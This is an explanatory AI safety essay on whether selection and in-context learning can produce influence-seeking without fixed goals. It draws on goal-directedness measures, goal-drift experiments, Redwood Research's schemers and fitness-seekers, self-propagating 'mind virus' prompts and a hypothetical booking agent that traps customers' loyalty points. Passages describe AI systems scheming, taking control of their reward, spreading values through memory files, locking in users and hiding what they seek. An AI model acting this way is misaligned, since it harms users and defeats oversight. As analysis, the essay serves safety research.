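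Demski ordered several examples by how much they resemble agents. A bottle cap has no sensors and never adjusts. A thermostat corrects the temperature whenever it drifts from a target. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat. It achieves difficult things in a changing environment, apparently without representing a target. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but probably steers by formula. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching. Demski thought things become agent-like somewhere before the chess program, and so before search appears.

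In-context reinforcement learning is mostly control in this sense. Demski classifies bandit problems as control because each pull gives the player a real gain or loss as well as information. The outer loop that trains a bandit network is selection, since only the final weights matter, and it produces a controller for the inner loop. People often design controllers this way, by searching through many candidates.

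If Demski is right, finding no search inside a network would be only partly reassuring. He suggests that a system without search would not plan a betrayal in advance, but could still push powerfully towards a bad outcome, the way a plant grows towards light. One commenter pointed out that a system that does search for plans may achieve nothing outside its own calculations if its model of the world is false.

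Demski says he has no precise definition of the distinction between selection and control and is still somewhat confused about it. Evolution, for example, is a selection process, but it runs continuously in the world like a controller. Calling a system a controller also doesn't settle whether it has a fixed goal. A thermostat controls the temperature just as well whether its owner can turn the dial or the manufacturer has glued it at 20 degrees, but only the glued one has anything like a fixed goal.

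### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarises the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in ascribing mental states such as goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Dennett called this way of treating a system the intentional stance, and it does not depend on what is inside the system. For example, someone playing against a chess program does well to assume that it wants to win, even if they know nothing about its code.

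By this standard, an in-context learner has a goal within an episode. If we know that it tends to settle on whatever has been rewarded, we can predict without knowing its weights that AdA will return to the combination that produced a black cube, or that a bandit network will return to the better arm. But the prediction changes with the next episode, so someone who saw a bandit network pull the left arm throughout one episode and assumed it wanted to do so would often be wrong in another. The test for a fixed goal is therefore whether a single goal helps predict the system's behavior across many contexts with different signals.

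Critics of the stance worry that it makes goals depend on the observer. Someone who doesn't understand thermostats might find it useful to assume that a thermostat wants the room to be warm, while an engineer wouldn't need that assumption. This matters less for safety, where the practical aim is to predict what a system will do. The more serious problem is that two different goals can produce the same behaviour until the situation changes. For example, a system that prefers doors and one that prefers red things will behave the same way when every door is red and nothing else is.

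### Habits in rats

Psychologists faced the same question about animals. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who study learning in rats, proposed that an action is goal-directed only if it depends on both the current value of its outcome and the link between the action and that outcome.

To test the first condition, an experimenter teaches a rat to press a lever for a sweet food. Later, the experimenter lets the rat eat the food away from the lever and then makes it feel sick. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it was pressing to get the food, it should now press less, even though pressing has never had a bad result. After very long training, rats often press as much as before, which psychologists call a habit. To test the second condition, the experimenter delivers the food just as often whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat should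 then press less.

A network can partly pass the first test. In another of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's simulations, adapted from an experiment with monkeys, only one of two targets gave a reward, and the rewarded target sometimes switched. After the frozen network encountered a change in one target's value, it also updated its estimate for the other, before any new experience of that target. However, it had learned in training that the two values always change together. The two-step task offers no evidence on the second test, because the links between moves and stages never changed.

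The animal criteria could make an AI system with a fixed goal look as if it acts from habit. Making a rat sick changes how much it wants the food, but changing the reward reported to an AI system changes only a number in its context. If the system has a fixed goal of its own, it may keep behaving the same way because that goal has not changed.

### Swapping the reward halfway through

One example shows how to separate these possibilities. An agent has two buttons. The left one releases a red token and the right one a blue token. For the first 50 presses, each red token adds 1 to the reward that the agent receives as input, and blue tokens add nothing. Three agents all press the left button almost every time, but for different reasons:

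- One has a fixed habit of pressing left.
- Another follows the reward signal in its context.
- Another has a fixed goal of collecting red tokens.

Halfway through the episode, the experimenter starts rewarding blue tokens instead of red ones. The agent that follows the signal switches to the right-hand button after a few unrewarded presses. The other two agents keep pressing the left button, so this swap alone cannot distinguish a habit from a fixed goal. To tell them apart, the experimenter also has to change which button releases which token.

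| Change after 50 presses | Fixed habit of pressing left | Follows the reward signal | Fixed goal of red tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue tokens now pay, and the buttons stay the same | Left | Right | Left |
| Red tokens still pay, but the buttons trade tokens | Left | Right | Right |
| Blue tokens now pay, and the buttons trade tokens | Left | Left | Right |

Each agent has a different pattern across the three rows. The last row shows a fixed goal most clearly, because the agent could keep earning reward by pressing left but gives that up to get red tokens.

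An experimenter could still mistake a slow learner for an agent with a habit. An agent might follow the signal but expect rewards to be stable because they never changed in its training. After 50 rewards in a row, it might need another 50 failures before an untried button looked as good, so it could press left for the whole second half of the episode. The experimenter can distinguish the two by running other episodes in which blue tokens are rewarded from the beginning. The slow learner will settle on the right button, while agents with a fixed habit or a fixed goal of red tokens will press left.

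The other difficulty is that the fixed goal might be the reward number itself. An agent that wanted a high number in every context would press the same buttons as the signal follower in all three rows. To tell them apart, the experimenter could add an instruction to collect red tokens and ignore the number because the meter is faulty. An agent whose goals come from its context might obey, whereas one with a fixed goal of a high number would still try to raise it. Failure to obey would be only weak evidence of a fixed goal, since many small networks cannot read instructions.

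Wang and Kurth-Nelson tampered with a signal in this way to imitate an experiment on rats. Their network chose between a safe lever that always gave a reward of 1 and a risky one that gave 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%. The part of the network that chose actions received reward prediction errors instead of rewards. With the weights frozen, the researchers lowered this signal whenever the risky lever gave a reward, and the network chose that lever less often. When they raised the signal after the risky lever failed, the network chose it more often. The rewards had not changed, but the part of the network that chose actions had no other information about them, so it would have behaved the same way if it had been pursuing the rewards rather than the signal. A good test has to let the agent observe the outcome separately from the signal, as the coloured tokens do.

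### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. The goal is a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a score.

A goal alone does not determine how competently an agent will pursue it. So the method considers a whole range of agents, from random to perfect, that pursue *U* with different degrees of reliability β and are otherwise as random as possible. It then picks the one that best predicts the real system. For the kinds of decision problem considered here, the measure is

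$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\left(\log \pi_{\beta}(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the policy of the imagined agent, and |A| is the number of available actions.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right and smells cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best predictor is an imagined mouse that also does so 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probabilities this predictor gives to the real mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and so does one that always avoids it, because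 avoiding it so reliably can't be an accident either.

The same calculation works for the three agents with buttons. Suppose the rewards swap after 50 of 100 presses and every agent reacts at once. The agent that follows the signal scores 0.69 per press for the goal of getting reward and 0 for the goal of getting red tokens, since it collects each colour half the time. The agent with a habit and the agent that wants red tokens both score 0.69 for red tokens and 0 for reward. If the buttons swap tokens instead of rewards, the agent with a habit scores 0 for red tokens, while the agent that wants them still scores 0.69. The measure can therefore separate two explanations only if the experiment includes a situation where they predict different actions.

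Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue first that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and each description leads to different predictions in another maze. (The objection that influence-seeking is itself just a goal raises a similar difficulty.) They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Every path is then equally good, so random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit of black holes. Finally, they argue that when two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows.

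These arguments show that no one can directly measure a system's true goal, but safety research can often manage with less information. An experimenter who wants to know whether a booking agent prioritizes low fares or its operator's instructions can put the two in conflict and observe what the agent does. The argument about competition is harder to avoid, because agents in markets constantly react to one another.

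MEG also does not distinguish an agent that doesn't pursue a goal from one that tries and fails, so AdA's failure at Spacer Tool could look like a lack of interest in bringing the objects together. A later method by Everitt and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard describe, first measures an agent's abilities in controlled settings and works out the best behaviour those abilities allow. It then tests how fully the agent uses its abilities on a task. This is a better way to judge motivation, provided the controlled settings reveal everything the agent can do.

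### Goal drift in language-model agents

Language-model agents usually get their goals from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the context. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues measured how well models keep to such a goal as the rest of the context fills up. They gave four models from 2024 the role of a portfolio manager in a simulated stock market. In some runs the system prompt told the model to maximize profits, and in others to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. News stories and emails then pushed the model towards the other goal without directly telling it to switch.

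The researchers scored drift by comparing each run with a run without pressure. If the model put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. When the goal was stated briefly in the prompt, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to maximize profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for models told to minimize emissions. Stating it more emphatically, as the model's "one and only goal", greatly reduced drift.

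In a harder version, the model had to pursue profits for a while so that it could cut emissions later, and then return to its original goal. Most models drifted further from that goal the longer they had pursued profits, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far more reliable. In 240 runs, it never bought fewer suitable stocks than in the comparison run, although in the hardest condition it often failed to sell the unsuitable ones it already had.

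Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Emptying the context without changing the portfolio removed the trend towards greater drift, so the portfolio's complexity was not the cause. Filling the context with a single repeated token caused much less drift than a real trading record of the same length, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause either. But when they replaced the model's own earlier replies with meaningless sentences, performance got worse as the number of these replies increased. They concluded that the models tended to continue the pattern of behaviour in their contexts. The evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

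In the button test, a language model might also keep pressing left after the swap because its context contains 50 left presses, even if it has no habit in its weights and no preference for red tokens. Clearing the context would remove this kind of habit, but not a habit or goal in the weights.

There are also faint signs that the models brought preferences from training. While designing the study, the researchers noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, the qualities developers train models to have. For example, an email saying that higher profits would help pension funds worked better than a blunt demand. The models also drifted further from the goal of profits than from the goal of low emissions, which could reflect a preference for low emissions. But the two conditions used different messages, and one set may simply have been more persuasive.

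*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models do better in the same stock market, mostly keeping to their goals even under adversarial pressure. However, many drifted when they started with a record of trades by a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. This fits the idea that models tend to continue patterns in their contexts, and suggests that the newer models avoided drift partly because their own records contained little of it.

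An agent that resists drift, meaning it keeps pursuing the same outcome despite pressure to change, does not necessarily have a fixed goal. A different sentence in the system prompt would make it pursue the opposite outcome just as persistently. The weights seem instead to supply a tendency to treat some parts of the context as more authoritative than others, such as the system prompt over an email. Even that tendency may not be a single trait, since *Inherited Goal Drift* found that models that were good at putting higher-ranking instructions first were not reliably better at resisting drift.

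An experimenter can use the five criteria to distinguish a fixed goal from one supplied by the context, but only by applying them across contexts with different instructions or rewards. The criteria were not designed for this purpose. The table compares four kinds of system, including planners that receive their goal as an input, such as the navigation app.

| Criterion | Fixed habit | Follows the reward in its context | Navigation app | Fixed goal |
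|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for options that score high on an internal objective | No | Possibly | Yes | Possibly |
| Uses feedback to steer towards an outcome | No | Yes | Yes, if it replans after a wrong turn | Yes, if it can observe the outcome |
| Is easier to predict if we assume a goal | Hardly | Yes, within an episode | Yes, once we know the destination | Yes, with the same goal in every context |
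| Responds to the value of an outcome and to the link between action and outcome | Neither | Both, once its context reveals the change | Both, if someone changes the destination or the map | The link, but not a change in the reported reward |
| Has a high MEG score | Only for goals that its usual action happens to serve | For the reported reward | For the current destination | For the same outcome in every context |

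## Can selection and in-context learning together produce influence-seeking without a goal?

Christiano's claim that selection could produce influence-seeking does not specify what would seek influence. The behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is more precise and tracks the patterns inside a system instead of the system as a whole. A pattern can be anything in a network that affects the network's actions, such as a habit, a rule of thumb or a desire.

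The behaviour a pattern causes affects what training reinforces and which version of the system the developer releases. These determine how much the pattern shapes the system's behaviour in use. For example, if a habit of apologising earns good ratings, training strengthens the habit and the released system apologises more. A pattern that does well in this loop is fit, in roughly the biological sense.

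### Fitness-seekers, schemers and kludges

Redwood Research describes three families of very fit patterns:

- **Fitness-seekers** want selection itself or something close to it, such as a high reward on the current task or a place in the deployed system.
- **Schemers** want something that selection would help them to get, such as a world full of paperclips in the long run.
- **Kludges** are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce the behaviour that training selects.

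All three can behave almost identically in training, so selection on behaviour cannot determine which one emerges, though other features, such as simplicity, might. A schemer has to reason that selection serves its long-term goal, and it needs some way to stop cooperating when that is no longer true. Training never uses this extra reasoning, so it may gradually disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker.

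Fitness-seekers also differ in what they want, and a proposed experiment called the honest test is meant to show this. A developer gives the system full control of its own reward inside an isolated container and truthfully tells it that it has this control. A system that wants reward should set the reward to its maximum, even though the developer will probably withdraw it afterwards. One that wants to keep shaping behaviour in deployment should not. A developer who discards every model that takes the reward may therefore end up with the second kind, which is harder to detect. Redwood Research treats these types as idealisations, expects real motivations to be mixed, and concedes that a system might not believe the developer.

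Fitness-seekers and schemers both have fixed goals, so only a kludge could seek influence without one. But a kludge tuned to past circumstances resembles the turtle hatchlings' fixed repertoire. Redwood Research suspects that rote patterns, such as hard-coding answers to faulty tests, are less dangerous because they involve less ambition and depend more on familiar conditions. A kludge could work beyond familiar conditions if one of its parts were an ability to learn in context.

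### From influence over behaviour to influence over the world

In the behavioral selection model, a pattern's influence means how much it shapes the system's own behaviour. A rule in a spelling checker may determine what the checker does on a billion phones without giving anyone power. The dispute about risk concerns influence over the world, such as money, access and control of institutions, so the argument needs a further step linking the two kinds of influence.

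Selection can favour actions that change a system's surroundings. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) discusses this possibility for population-based training, a method that trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Suppose the learners predict which news stories their readers will open, and one happens to steer its readers towards a few predictable topics. Its score rises, and at the next replacement its weights replace those of a learner that left its readers' tastes alone, even though no learner aimed to change anyone's taste.

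For systems that do have goals, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues both for and against the step. The case against it is that many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy. A system that wants a high reward for its current task gains little from overthrowing anyone, and a copy working on another task has no stake in that reward. Even a system that wants to do the work throughout deployment may not be ambitious enough to disempower humanity.

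On the other hand, a very capable system might find that taking control is a more reliable way to secure its reward than trusting people to keep granting it. Redwood Research adds that a system whose place in deployment is already safe has little more to gain in the short run, so a slight preference for long-term influence could begin to matter more. This is speculation, and it doesn't apply to a system without a goal. Such a system could become influence-seeking only if the actions that keep it in use also happen to bring it power.

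### One hundred customers

Suppose 100 customers use a booking agent one after another, and each then decides whether to keep it. The payoff of an action is the chance that the customer keeps the agent. Training covered two options. Option A, a plain list of flights, has a payoff of 0.5, and option B, a single recommendation with reasons, has a payoff of 0.6.

The airline then adds a feature that creates option C, which is to move a customer's loyalty points into an account that only the agent can operate. This option scores 0.9 because a customer who leaves would lose the points. The agent's context records what it did for each customer and whether the customer stayed.

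An agent with a fixed repertoire does best by always choosing B, and keeps 60 customers on average. Another agent tries each option five times and then repeats the one with the best record. If it identifies C, it keeps

$$5(0.5 + 0.6 + 0.9) + 85 \times 0.9 = 10 + 76.5 = 86.5$$

Five tries are not always enough for the agent to settle on C. If it breaks ties at random, it settles on C about 82% of the time, on B 12% and on A 6%. The average over all cases is 81.3 customers, still far more than 60.

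The agent's rule does not mention customers' loyalty, the agent's future or power. The agent would find C just as quickly if C were simply a better service, such as a free change of seat. So the rule leads to influence-seeking only because locking customers in is what works on this site.

The result depends on three conditions: the agent can reach C, feedback that tracks continued use is visible in its context, and enough customers remain for it to benefit from what it learns. The table shows what happens when each condition fails, assuming that the agent tries A, B and C in that order and always identifies the option with the best results on record.

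| Situation | What the learning agent does | Customers it keeps | Customers the fixed repertoire keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | Settles on C | 86.5 | 60 |
| The site blocks C | Tries A and B, then settles on B | 59.5 | 60 |
| The context shows no results | Settles on any option at random | 66.7 | 60 |
| The context shows only whether the fare was the lowest, and B does best on that | Settles on B | 61 | 60 |
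| Only ten customers remain | Tries A and B but never reaches C | 5.5 | 6 |

The result in the third row is better than it looks. Choosing at random beats the repertoire here only because C happens to be so good. If C's payoff were 0.1, the same agent would keep 40 customers.

With *T* customers, the learning agent's advantage is 0.3*T* − 3.5, so it is ahead from the twelfth customer on. For real assistants, the second condition is probably the hardest to meet, because a customer usually cancels a subscription weeks after the conversation, when the agent's context is gone. But the company has records of cancellations, and it may well show them to an agent it has asked to improve its sales.

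### Selection for an ability to learn

Training cannot have selected the agent for using C, because C did not exist. It could have selected the agent for trying new options, but only if new options had often been worth trying.

Suppose a fraction *q* of past episodes offered a new option as good as C, and the rest offered one that paid only 0.1. In those bad episodes the learning agent keeps 6 + 85 × 0.6 = 57 customers, three fewer than the repertoire. Selection favours learning if its gains outweigh these losses:

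$$q\,(0.3T - 3.5) > 3(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{3}{0.3T - 0.5}$$

For selection to favour learners, good surprises have to turn up in about 10% of episodes when each episode has 100 customers, and in about 55% when it has 20. The threshold is higher in short episodes because the agent loses as much by exploring but has less time to benefit from what it finds. Long episodes therefore favour learners even where most novelties are worthless.

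Biology offers a precedent for selection that acts through learning. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated organisms with 20 possible connections in their brains, and only one arrangement of these connections was useful. Each connection had a gene that fixed it as present, fixed it as absent or left it open. An organism tried random settings for its open connections and kept the useful arrangement if it found it. It passed on its genes to its offspring, but not what it had learned.

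Without learning, a random arrangement is right about once in a million times (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), and an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none. Learning makes the right arrangement easier to find. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) reports that a quarter of the genes were right at the start, a quarter wrong and half open. An organism has no wrong gene with probability 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so a population of 1,000 begins with about three such organisms. A typical one has about 13 open connections, which gives 8,192 possible settings. With 1,000 guesses, the limit in the simulation, it has an 11% chance of finding the right one, and selection can then favour the organisms that do.

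*How to Shift Bias* reports that average fitness, on a scale from 1 to 20, reached about 11.6 after 50 generations with learning, compared with an expected value of about 1 without it.

Critics later questioned how general the effect was. *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014) called the speed-up an illusion in its subtitle. Fernando and colleagues explain that if half the genes start out right and half wrong, evolution without learning finds the target just as quickly on average. But with Hinton and Nowlan's original settings, *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (2017) found that learning made the population about a million times more likely to end up with every member carrying the target trait.

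Hinton and Nowlan's simulation is an imperfect precedent for the booking agent, because the useful arrangement of connections never changed. Over the generations, genes that set the right connections replaced many of those that left connections open to learning, so selection first favoured the ability to learn the arrangement and later favoured having it built in. Hinton and Nowlan noted that there was little pressure to fix the last few connections, since learning could find them in a few guesses. They distinguished their result from the more familiar point that learning is useful when surroundings are unpredictable.

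Fernando and colleagues tested selection in that second situation. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next, and selection acted on the total reward. In another, a network had to reproduce a different wave each time. A network that could not learn could at best evolve to produce the average of all the waves. Evolution found starting weights from which a few updates could fit a new task. These networks learned by changing their weights, which the researchers then reset, so this was not in-context learning. But the same logic applies to meta-reinforcement learning, and a trick that worked for only one wave or direction could not have survived selection.

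### What outlasts an episode

One reason for comfort is that influence is hard to accumulate when what an agent learns in context disappears with that context. The booking agent, for example, might discover the loyalty account on Monday and start Tuesday knowing nothing about it.

How much this helps depends on how long discovery takes. An agent that starts with a note saying that C works best can skip exploring, which adds 3.5 customers to its total in each episode. In an episode of 100 customers, that raises the total from 86.5 to 90, a gain of 4%. In an episode of ten, it raises the total from 5.5 to 9, because an agent without a note never gets to try C. A note can help even if the first agent doesn't discover C. If that agent records only that it has tried A and B, the next can start with C.

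Memory files already contain lessons of this kind. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers gave agents a record of past successes and failures. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that had scored well before but harmed the interests of users or others. In one version of the tests, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves, so that version shows that models will follow such a record but not that they would produce one. *ANCHOR* (2026) describes the same failure as a tendency to learn shortcuts from whatever coincided with success, and tests for it in sales, finance, medicine and server management.

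*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that cause the agents adopting them to pass them on. A language model repeatedly rewrote a pool of opening instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best. They then gave one of these versions to a single agent in a team of six that shared a programming task. This agent could only send messages, so it had to persuade the others to adopt the idea. The researchers counted an agent as infected if its memory file clearly advocated the idea at the end.

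In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted a love of whales and planned a project to preserve underwater sound. Agents built on Gemini 3 Flash and two other models came to believe in the supremacy of AI, but those built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Ideas also spread along chains of agents whose contexts the researchers wiped between meetings, because the agents wrote the ideas into files. A short warning in the agents' instructions made them almost completely immune, and the researchers call the risk real but currently limited. The texts that spread had no goals of their own, but they contained instructions to spread the idea. The context therefore supplied a goal, and the experiments do not show that influence-seeking can arise with no goal anywhere.

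A second carrier is training on outputs, as in McKee-Reid and colleagues' experiment with exploits found in context. The third is copying by users, which spread the Sydney character to other companies' models. *Persona Parasitology* discusses a later case, the "Spiral Personas", which pass between users and models through texts that enthusiasts call seeds and spores. Because people do much of the copying, a persona can spread without any one model remembering it.

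Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that carriers also select among values. Unlike a system that cares only about today's task, one that cares about its long-term influence has a reason to leave notes for later copies. So a disposition could become common during deployment even if it hardly ever appeared in earlier tests. Redwood Research acknowledged in the post that there were no clear examples yet. It later cited the period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X as an example of a character trait spreading this way.

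A reader of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* replied that selection among written memories is probably weaker and more benign than reinforcement learning. If training had not produced a desire for power, the reader thought, deployment was very unlikely to do so. This argument is persuasive for desires, which are complicated and would have to come from somewhere, but less persuasive for a note that customers stay when the agent holds their points. Such a note contains no bad values, and later agents would keep it because it works. Developers have simple defences, including memory in plain text that people can read, separate memories for different copies, and regular resets.

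### Influence that training never rewarded

Another objection is that training can reinforce a strategy only if the system sometimes uses it. An agent that practises on a sealed copy of an airline's website cannot win loyal customers, money or access to other computers, so training never rewards it for gaining them. On this view, the agent would have no reason to start seeking them in the real world.

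The booking agent needed no training in gaining influence, because it only had to try C and see that customers stayed. It is a better example than the common one, that people launch rockets although nothing in their evolutionary past rewarded it. People launched rockets because they wanted things that rockets could give them, such as satellites and military advantage, so that example is little help in explaining a system without goals.

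The objection still applies in another form, because C has to be something the agent would try. Systems learn their tasks in small settings and may not extend them further. An agent that has to get a customer onto a flight could raise the chance of success slightly by reserving seats on ten flights. It probably won't consider this if it has learned to book a seat rather than to make a seat as certain as possible. For the same reason, it may never think of a loyalty account as part of booking. In Spacer Tool, AdA could physically have pushed one object with another, but it did not find that solution.

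The protection this gives depends on the size of the opportunity. Training often rewards flattery, so flattering a customer into coming back is a new instance of a familiar behavior. Moving points into a closed account is at most a new combination of familiar ideas for a model that has read about loyalty schemes. Taking control of an airline would require a long series of steps with little visible success along the way, and trial and error seldom finds such a series.

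### When the signal belongs to the user

The booking agent learned from a record of which customers stayed. Most assistants instead see what the user asked for and how the user reacted. An in-context learner follows the signal it has. If customers say they want low fares and no ties, it should therefore settle on B and keep 61 customers, as in the fourth row of the table. On this view, the ability to adapt makes systems more obedient.

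Redwood Research sees some promise in this even for fitness-seekers. If a system trusts what its developers tell it about its reward, they could redirect it by changing the description, without further training. But this openness also makes the system easier for outsiders to steer, because they could credibly promise it a reward.

Selection also affects which signals a system treats as success. Suppose a company runs two versions of the agent, both of which learn from their users. The first treats a word of thanks as success and settles on B, keeping 61 of every 100 customers. The second treats a return visit as success and settles on C, keeping 86.5. If the company divides its traffic each month in proportion to the customers each version kept the month before, and the second version starts with 10% of the traffic, it will have 56% after seven months. This can happen without anyone at the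 company choosing return visits as an objective or knowing why the second version does better.

This reply weakens the claim it defends. The preference for return visits is now in the weights of the winning version and no longer depends on what any particular customer asks for, so it begins to look like a fixed goal.

### The functionalist dilemma

Suppose the airline closes the loyalty account. The agent finds that customers also stay if it alone stores their passport details. When a regulator forbids this, the agent starts selling trips in linked pairs, so that every customer always has a booking outstanding. Most people would say that the agent wants to keep its customers. A functionalist would say that this is literally true, because on that view having a goal is being organised to bring about some outcome in varied circumstances.

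A pattern therefore cannot be both adaptable in seeking influence and free of goals. If it can gain influence by only one route, it is a fixed habit and will miss new openings, but if it finds influence by many routes, it has influence as its goal.

There is some room, however, because the constant element may be the agent's response to a record rather than the outcome the record describes. If a fault swapped "stayed" and "left" in the agent's context, A, B and C would appear to succeed 50%, 40% and 10% of the time. The agent that follows the record would settle on A and keep 52.5 customers. An agent with a fixed goal of keeping customers would stay with C, if it could see from the bookings that the same people were coming back. The first agent finds many routes to influence, but only while influence is recorded as success in its context. By the criteria for a goal, it has a goal within the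 episode but no fixed goal across episodes.

If the version that the company selected for seven months prefers return visits under every instruction and looks for them wherever it can, the functionalist is right that it has a goal, even if it makes no explicit calculation. Redwood Research says that systems that seek a high return on each action can have most of their reasoning stored in advance, and only have to behave as though they want the return. So a system can seek influence without a fixed goal, but continued selection may give it one.

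A deflationist would answer that whether we call this a goal makes no difference to the risk. In the original example, about 76 of the last 85 customers cannot leave without losing their points, whether the agent wanted this or merely repeated what had worked. The deflationist is right about the harm, and this is a good reason not to wait for philosophers to agree on what a goal is before dealing with such systems.

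Whether the agent has a fixed goal affects which remedies will work. If the company removes renewals from the context and shows the agent only fares, an agent that follows the record goes back to recommending cheap flights. An agent with a fixed goal of keeping customers would have a reason to look for the missing information elsewhere and to hide that it was looking.
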